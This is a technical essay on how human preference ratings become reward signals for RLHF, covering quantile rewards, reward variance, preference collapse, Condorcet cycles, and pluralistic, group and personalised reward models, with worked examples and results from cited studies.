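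A stronger effective KL penalty could explain part of PAR's advantage. The listed KL coefficient is 0.005, but a sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, so PAR shrinks reward differences at least fourfold, and its coefficient is equivalent to at least 0.02 on the original reward scale. Min-max rescaling also shrinks rewards if their range is wide. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with untransformed rewards. Tuning the coefficient separately for each transformation would make the comparison fairer.

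PAR also helped on a second dataset with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, where PPO with unchanged rewards eventually collapsed. It made little difference with Qwen3-4B, which didn't collapse, and the benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value network to destabilise. Two of the paper's authors judged 200 responses from PAR policies and preferred them to the starting model's 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, but didn't judge responses from PPO with unchanged rewards. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training before the policy gets worse.

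### Ranking a response against the reference policy

The quantile reward in QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues' method, discards the size of the original rewards altogether. It is the fraction of reference-policy responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the response:

R_q(x, y) = P( r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y) ), with y′ drawn from π_ref

This quantile describes a response's rank among other responses, whereas the quantile summaries discussed earlier describe one response's scores across people. A developer could use either or both. To estimate the rank, the developer samples a few responses to each prompt from the reference policy before training, then counts how many score no higher than the new response.

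If ties are rare, the reference policy's own quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes the normalising constant of the optimal policy easy to calculate:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy then gives a target for each response:

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = R_q(x, y) − β log Z

QRPO trains the policy to match this target by minimising the squared error, so it can learn from stored responses and doesn't need PPO. With β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so a response becomes more likely only if it ranks in the top 23% of reference responses, or the top 5% with β = 0.01.

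The quantile reward would also work in PPO. It depends only on the responses' ranks, so standardising the original reward or passing it through a sigmoid doesn't change it. Assuming no ties, a given β also gives the optimal policy the same KL divergence from the reference policy on every prompt. With β = 0.1, this divergence is about 1.3, even on prompts where all the responses are almost equally good and the ranks may mostly reflect the reward model's errors.

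The quantile reward also removes the difference between mild and strict summaries. If the reference policy writes only A and B, each half the time, any summary that puts A above B gives A a quantile reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then writes A about 148 times as often as B, whether the original gap was 0.01 or 3.5.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with their own method and 225 with each of three others: DPO and SimPO, which learn from preferred and rejected responses, and REBEL, which learns from differences in reward. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies based on two models, with the training dataset in brackets.

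| Method | Llama 8B (Magpie-Air) | Llama 8B (UltraFeedback) | Mistral 7B (Magpie-Air) | Mistral 7B (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. These results support QRPO as a complete method, but they don't show how much the quantile reward contributed, because the methods also use different losses. None of the comparisons includes PPO.

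Reference responses become less informative as the policy improves. Once the policy beats nearly all of them, a good response and an excellent one both get a reward close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds. This lets the reward distinguish good responses from excellent ones again, but it also moves the policy further from the original model with each round.

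### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Two reward models can rank every response identically and still train a policy at very different speeds. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) explains this using reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ between the policy's responses to one prompt. Reward variance is separate from people's disagreement about a single response. If a policy writes A and B equally often, using the mean as the reward gives a reward variance of zero, however much people disagree about B, because A and B have the same mean. Penalizing that disagreement with a variance penalty (λ = 0.5) raises the reward variance to 0.19, and using the minimum raises it to 3.06.

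When the reward variance is low, the gradient is small, so training changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Dividing all rewards by 10 reduces V by a factor of 100, so rescaling can slow learning even if the developer also divides β by 10 to preserve the optimum. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Normalising the advantages can offset much of the effect of scale.

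To test this, they treated the reward model ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and made a copy that ranked responses identically but with smaller differences between scores. They put all rewards on a common scale and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO. Training with the copy raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, though the compressed copy contributes to the negative correlation.

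A reward can have high variance and still be wrong. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. A strict summary can similarly make a policy quickly learn to avoid disputed responses, whether or not it should. These experiments used RLOO and GRPO, so the size of the effect may differ in PPO.

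*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes adjusting the rewards within each GRPO group to increase their variance while keeping their mean and order. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so multiplying the rewards by a constant would not affect the advantages. The method therefore has to change the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, which also changes the optimal policy. If those gaps came from a carefully chosen summary of the preference distribution, the adjustment does not preserve them.

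### Preference collapse

Even a perfect reward model can produce a policy that almost never expresses a minority's preference. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer one response to another. If the reference policy writes each response half the time and β = 1, the optimal policy writes the majority's choice 70% of the time, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, it does so about 99.98% of the time. Ten rounds of training with β = 1 have the same optimum if each round's result becomes the next round's reference policy.

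Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse" and trace it to the reference policy. With β = 1, if the reference policy produces the majority's choice 90% of the time instead of half the time, the optimal policy produces it about 95% of the time. If the reference policy produces it only 10% of the time, the optimal policy produces it about 21% of the time. As the reference policy's share approaches 0 or 1, so does the optimal policy's. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the broader f-divergence family doesn't remove this bias.

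Whether a policy should give answers in proportion to people's preferences depends on its purpose. A restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish needs to know how its customers are divided, and a model that always names the majority's favourite would mislead it. But if users are split 70/30 between two answers and each receives one at random in those proportions, only 58% get the answer they prefer, while always giving the majority's choice would satisfy 70%. Xiao and colleagues seek to match preferences only on questions without a single correct answer.

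### A regulariser that matches preferences

To make the policy match the reward model's preferences, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a function R(π) of each response's probability. For one prompt with possible responses i = 1, …, k, training should maximise

Σᵢ πᵢ (rᵢ + R(πᵢ))

and the best policy should be πᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ). The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the best policy every response has the same derivative, κ:

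rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = κ

The desired policy also means that rᵢ = log πᵢ + c, where c is the same for every response. The second and third terms on the left are the derivative of πR(π), so

d/dπ [πR(π)] = −log π + constant

Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The terms with C₁ and C₂ add only a constant to the average over responses, so a developer can leave them out of training. The objective is then the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x), which is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The developer could get the same objective in ordinary PPO by setting β = 1 and subtracting log π_ref(y | x) from the reward.

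The result depends on the reward being in Bradley–Terry units. If the developer divides the rewards by s, the entropy term needs a weight of 1/s to produce the same match. A mean score from a table of categories has no natural entropy weight, because a one-point difference doesn't correspond to any particular split of the vote.

The basic method doesn't work well for language, because most token strings are nonsense and the entropy term rewards the policy for writing them. With OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability is at least a threshold α, and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere.

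The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The formula applies the threshold to the probability of a whole response, but a 100-token response would have a probability far below 0.1 even if each token had a probability of 0.9. The experiments therefore presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens. If so, the proof about whole responses doesn't directly cover them.

Xiao and colleagues used PPO to train OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B on a public version of HH-RLHF. They generated two responses to each test prompt and measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's preference. With Llama and β = 1, the divergence was 2.23 with ordinary RLHF and 1.57 with the new method. The table gives some of the OPT results, where each β is a factor by which the rewards were divided.

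| OPT-1.3B setting | Divergence from reward model | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| Matching, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 1 | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| Matching, β = 1, α = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |
| Matching, β = 1, α = 0.1 | 1.10 | 256 | 20.82 | 0.60 |

The new method reduced the divergence in all these settings, but the policies were still far from matching the reward model's preferences. For comparison, if the reward model's preference between two responses is 70/30, a policy that writes them equally often has a divergence of only 0.09. The responses also became more than twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses the reference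 policy already favours. Their main measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it doesn't show whether the policy's answers match what people prefer.

A policy can also match preferences between individual strings of text and still misrepresent the split of opinions. Suppose there are 100 ways to phrase the majority's answer and 300 ways to phrase the minority's, and 70% of people prefer any majority phrasing to any minority phrasing. A perfectly matched policy gives each majority phrasing a weight of 7 and each minority phrasing a weight of 3. The total weights are then 700 and 900, so the policy would express the majority's opinion only about 44% of the time. To reproduce the 70/30 split, a developer would first have to group responses that express the same view.

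## What one number leaves out, and how to measure it

Turning people's scores into a reward loses information in two ways. First, responses with different preference distributions can get the same reward, as A and B do when the reward is the mean. Second, information is lost before the developer chooses a summary, because a preference distribution records how many people gave each score but not who they were. It therefore can't show whether the people who like one response are the same people who like another.

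Switching to another summary only changes which distributions get the same number. The average of the lowest quarter of scores gives A and B different numbers, but it gives B −1, the same as a response that everyone scores at −1. PPO would treat those two responses alike, although 87.5% of people give B the top score. With three or more possible scores, no continuous summary can give every distribution its own number.

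### Three raters and a cycle

To see what goes missing with the raters' identities, suppose three people score three responses.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each response gets one score of 1, one of 2 and one of 3. The three distributions are identical, so every summary of them gives all three responses the same reward, and the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. Yet raters 1 and 2 prefer Y to X, raters 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and raters 2 and 3 prefer X to Z.

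The hidden majority can be much larger than two-thirds. Suppose 100 people score a response, each giving a different score from 1 to 100. Each person scores a second response one point higher, except the person who gave 100, who gives it 1. The two score distributions are still identical, but 99 of the 100 people prefer the second response.

The tie is correct if a point means the same to everyone, because 99 people gain a point each and one person loses 99. If the scores only show each person's order of preference, the reward doesn't reflect that 99 people prefer one option and one prefers the other.

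Even a developer who knew all the pairwise votes couldn't find a reward that agrees with the majority on every pair in the three-rater case. The reward would have to put Y above X, X above Z and Z above Y, which no set of numbers can do. Social choice theorists call majority preferences that loop like this a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle. If there are no ties and no cycles, some response beats all the others. The developer can give it the highest reward, then repeat the process with the remaining responses.

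They also show that checking three responses at a time is enough to detect any cycle. If a longer cycle exists and the third of three consecutive responses beats the first, those three form a cycle by themselves. If the first beats the third, leaving out the second gives a shorter cycle, and the argument repeats until a cycle of three is found.

How often cycles occur is less clear. When Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of the population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle. They also prove that with at least three labellers and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This bound approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes it as a result about a growing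 pool of annotators.

The theorem assumes that each person draws a ranking at random, independently of everyone else, and that no response is overwhelmingly more popular than another. Real people reject some answers for the same reasons, which makes cycles rarer. A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle, but a policy can write a fourth that a majority prefers to each of them.

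When no response beats all the others, the reference policy determines how often the fine-tuned model writes each one. If the reference policy writes X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each, equal rewards leave those shares unchanged. A policy that always wrote Y would beat this one in 62% of comparisons. Nash learning uses no scalar reward. With a negligible KL penalty, it would move towards writing each response a third of the time, a mixture that no policy beats more than half the time.

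Liu and colleagues present such mixtures as a way of preserving minority preferences. But they also prove that Nash learning settles on a single response whenever one beats every other, even with only 51% of the vote in each comparison. So it represents minorities only when no response beats all the others.

### How much of the variation the response explains

Siththaranjan and colleagues use r² to measure how much a mean reward leaves out across a dataset. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses' means. In their Gaussian models, the unexplained share (1 − r²) was 11% for helpfulness labels, 23% for harmlessness labels and 47% for the two combined. Pooling the labels hid which instruction the rater was following, and r² made this detectable without access to the instructions.

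The value of r² depends on how much the responses differ in quality as well as on how much people disagree, so the 0.89 on the helpfulness labels doesn't mean that people nearly agree about every response. For a set containing only A and B, r² is 0 because their means are equal. Adding a response that everyone scores at −3 raises r² to 0.82, although people disagree about B as much as before. A developer can meaningfully compare r² values only on similar sets of responses and with the same type of model, since the categorical models' values were lower throughout.

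Calculating r² separately for each prompt and then averaging is also safer, because arbitrary differences in score level between prompts could inflate the variance of the means.

Even a perfect estimate of r² can't reveal a cycle. The value is 0 for X, Y and Z, but it would also be 0 if rater 1 gave every response a 1, rater 2 gave every response a 2 and rater 3 gave every response a 3. Those raters would differ only in how strict they are, and none of them would prefer any response to another.

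A developer who knows who gave each score can distinguish these cases by splitting it into four parts:

score = overall average + rater's leniency + response's quality + remainder

In the cycle, every rater and every response has an average of 2, so all the variance is in the remainder. With the strict and lenient raters, all the variance comes from differences in leniency. Leniency doesn't affect which response a rater prefers, so the variance of the remainder is a better measure of how much raters disagree about which response to prefer. That variance also includes the effect of careless scoring, which the developer can estimate by asking some raters to score the same response twice.

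### Comparing predictions with repeated ratings

A more direct test is to collect several ratings of each response and compare them with the reward model's predicted distribution. Wang and colleagues did this in 2026 for their diffusion reward model, using HelpSteer2 ratings from 0 to 4. One baseline predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response, and another predicted a single score. The table gives the transport distance, in rating points, and the sum of the absolute differences in vote share at each score, which ranges from 0 to 2.

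| Prediction | Helpfulness, transport | Helpfulness, shares | Correctness, transport | Correctness, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Overall distribution | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Single score | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.39 |

The diffusion model did best on helpfulness. On correctness, it placed votes closer to the right scores on average, but its vote shares were slightly less accurate than those of a baseline that ignores the response.

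Some of the remaining distance arises because most HelpSteer2 responses have only three to five raters. Suppose half of the population rates a response 1 and the other half rates it 3. A reward model that predicted this split exactly would still be an average of 0.5 points away from the ratings of three random people. Without an estimate of the distance that even a perfect model would have, a developer can't tell how much of the 0.80 comes from the model's errors.

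In the same study, the helpfulness ratings of 43% of responses spanned at least two points, those of 28% fell into separate clusters, and those of 24% included both low and high scores. A mean with a small error bar would describe many of these ratings badly. People also compared pairs of responses in MultiPref, and they disagreed about which response was better overall on 46% of pairs. They disagreed far less about harmlessness, where judgements were fully consistent on 87% of examples.

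Several peaks in the diffusion model's output are only a weak sign that people disagree. About 53% of responses with several peaks have helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all responses. Some of the other 47% may also involve real disagreement that a small panel of raters missed.

### Disputed pairs and prompts

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why raters disagree. By their definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read a sample of these pairs from each dataset and recorded one or more causes for each pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and format in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of each sample, the prompt was ambiguous and the two responses were based on different readings of it. Errors in the responses were a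 cause in 14% and 24%, so some of the disagreement may come from raters missing a mistake.

They then tested whether reward models based on Llama-3-8B could detect disputed pairs, where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random pair on which raters agree. Guessing gives 0.5.

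| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Gaussian, independent scores | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Gaussian, correlated scores | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities of the five ratings | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

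For the Bradley–Terry models, a small gap between the two scores counted as a sign of dispute. In theory, training on all the votes should shrink the gap on disputed pairs, but on new prompts the gap identified disputed pairs no better than guessing. So a developer who trains an ordinary reward model on every vote still can't assume that a small gap indicates disagreement.

The correlated Gaussian model accounts for the same person judging both responses. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, the variance of the difference is σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b). During training, Zhang and colleagues set ρ according to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. The model also learns from the strength of each preference. A difference within 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These fixed thresholds set the scale of the scores,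 which plain comparisons don't determine. Because the model changes both the correlation and the labels, the results don't show which change helped more.

Adding correlation to a Gaussian model wouldn't be enough to reproduce the three-rater cycle. The three responses have the same mean, so the model would predict a 50% preference in every pair, whatever the correlation.

Accuracy on disputed prompts also needs careful interpretation. In their hate-speech study, Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output layer for each of 106 annotators. It was slightly more accurate than the majority-label and soft-label classifiers on undisputed posts (83%) but less accurate on disputed ones (54.5%). Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the model can't recover what majority labels discard. But they averaged the layers' outputs before scoring them, which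 again discards annotator identity, and they measured accuracy against the majority label. A fairer test would measure whether each layer predicts its own annotator's labels, or whether the predicted share for each label matches the annotators' votes.

These tests all examine the reward model or classifier. To test the policy after PPO, developers often ask an AI judge to compare its responses with another model's, but this can hide disagreement between people. Using a standard judging prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge picked a winner on 73.8% of disputed MultiPref pairs, about as often as on pairs where people agreed (73.1%). They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. On 21 of them, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. When a model asked the user to clarify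 an ambiguous request, it lost in five of six cases. A policy trained to respect a minority's objections, or to ask which answer the user wants, could therefore appear to have become worse.

### Results for separate groups

A reward model can perform well on average across raters and still fail one group badly. If it predicts the preferences of 80% of people with 80% accuracy and those of the other 20% with 30% accuracy, its overall accuracy is 70%. The simplest check is to calculate accuracy, average reward and the share of very low scores for each group, along with the number of raters behind each figure.

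An evenly divided population can contain groups that lean strongly in opposite directions. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians on whether ethnic Malays and indigenous groups should keep special privileges. Nationally, 49% favoured keeping them and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model that predicted a 49–48 split for everyone would match the national figures but misrepresent both groups.

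Group results can still hide sharp disagreement among people with the same recorded traits, and estimates for small groups are unreliable. The check also requires annotator identities, which few datasets keep.

### Acceptable answers that don't win

People can also accept several answers to the same question. When asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to local questions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not.

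On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Picking one winner would discard the other acceptable responses. The response in position C won on 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how willing participants were to accept responses. They accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each response had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The figure therefore can't show that the extra responses appealed to particular cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted some pragmatic advice, but two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career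 obligations.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A scalar reward can give credit to responses other than the most popular one. If the reward is the share of people who accept a response, one accepted by two people out of three gets 0.67. But PPO can amplify the gap between this response and one that everyone accepts. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the original model's odds of producing the unanimously accepted response rather than the other by about 28. A developer could instead give a reward of 1 to every response that at least two-thirds of people accept. The reward would then favour none of these responses over another, but it would also ignore any real difference in quality between them.

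### Several reward functions

A developer can avoid forcing everyone's preferences into one ranking by training several reward functions. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each function a weight and let it vote for the response it scores higher. The predicted share of people who prefer response a to response b is

p̂(a, b) = Σⱼ αⱼ 1[rⱼ(a) > rⱼ(b)]

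where αⱼ is the weight of reward function j and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated if these shares match the real vote shares. The calibration error is the average of the squared differences.

Three equally weighted reward functions, each copying one rater's ranking of X, Y and Z, reproduce every two-thirds majority exactly. Their combined votes form a cycle, even though no individual function contains one.

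Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of reward functions whose size is proportional to 1/ε can achieve a calibration error of ε, regardless of the number of people. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares. They therefore build the set one reward function at a time. They train the first on vote shares, train the next to predict the remaining error, then readjust all the weights.

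They tested this on four datasets with eight reward models per set, based on Llama-3-8B. Sets of two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

That comparison favours the method because it treats a single reward function as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring response. On a 70/30 split, such a function has an error of at least 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can use the margin between the two scores to predict 70% with no error. It does fail on the three-rater cycle, where it predicts 50% for each pair, but the error is only 0.028. The stronger argument for several functions is that each can train its own policy, whereas a single Bradley–Terry model trains one policy that may almost always produce the response the majority prefers.

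As with the distances between distributions, small panels set a floor on the error. With n random raters and a true share p, the observed share has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.05 for a 70/30 split and four raters. On average, this adds the same amount to the measured error of every reward model tested on the same data, so comparisons between models remain fair.

Pairwise vote shares also don't determine which rankings people hold. Suppose half the people in one population rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In a second population, half rank them Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, yet Y is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. A reward function calibrated to one population's votes would match the other's equally well.

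For each reward function added, the developer has to train and store another reward model and policy. The developer also has to decide whether the system should show several answers, combine them into one, pick a policy at random according to the weights, or let the user choose one. Halpern and colleagues checked that the functions chose different responses from a fixed pool, but didn't train the separate policies. Telling one model to adopt different viewpoints would take less training and storage, but they cite evidence that this often produces inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

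### Group and personalised rewards

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, each group can have its own reward function while the system keeps a single policy. A max-min objective trains that policy for whichever group is doing worst:

max over π of min over g of { E[r_g(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here r_g is group g's reward function. PPO can work towards this by training on a weighted average of the groups' rewards and shifting weight to the worst-off group during training. Chua and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a method of this kind.

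The result of max-min training depends heavily on the relative scale of the groups' scores. In the college-application example, if we ignore the KL penalty and the policy mentions the Pell Grant with probability q, low-income students get 10q on average and the others get 1 − q. The lower of these averages is highest when the two are equal, at q = 1/11. The policy therefore mentions the grant only about 9% of the time, because even rare mentions give low-income students a high average. If we divide low-income students' scores by 10, the policy mentions the grant half the time. Max-min training can't reliably protect a minority until the developer has put the groups' scores on a meaningful common scale.

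Using a separate reward function for each group also requires enough ratings from every group. Halpern and colleagues point out that group-based methods depend on fixed groups and can run short of data. Each group's reward function also hides disagreement within that group, just as a single reward function does for the whole population.

A personalised reward model takes information about the user as input. In the three-rater example, the policy can then write Z for rater 1, Y for rater 2 and X for rater 3. Each rater gets a response they score at 3, whereas any policy that ignores the user averages 2. In the grant example, mentioning the grant only to low-income students raises average utility from 2 to 2.8.

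Personalisation requires the system to learn enough about each user, including new ones. Halpern and colleagues note that such methods may need strong assumptions about how users' preferences relate to one another, and can create echo chambers. Personalisation is also the wrong remedy when a response harms people other than the user. For example, someone who wants to cut down a stop sign may rate instructions for doing so highly, but the drivers who depend on the sign have no say in that rating.

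### When one number is what the developer wants

A policy gives only one response at a time, so there has to be some way to trade off the preferences of readers who want different things. Keeping several reward functions postpones that choice until the system picks a policy or combines the answers. Max-min training favours the worst-off group. Putting the choice in the reward lets the developer write the rule down, test it and apply it consistently.

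On some subjects, a developer may want the system to be consistent, for example by refusing whenever a credible group of readers considers a response unsafe. This is close to using the minimum rating as the reward. Halpern and colleagues accept that reproducing the population's views may be inappropriate on highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. They also warn that frequent refusals make a system less useful and that supposedly neutral answers can carry hidden biases.

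Whether this defence holds seems to depend on what people disagree about. Many of the disputes in Zhang and colleagues' samples were about length and format. Users could settle those with a setting or a follow-up request, so there is little reason to train one compromise for everyone. But when a dispute is about harm to other people, letting each user choose doesn't protect those who would be harmed, so a single rule may be the only workable answer. The distribution can still show who would object to that rule.
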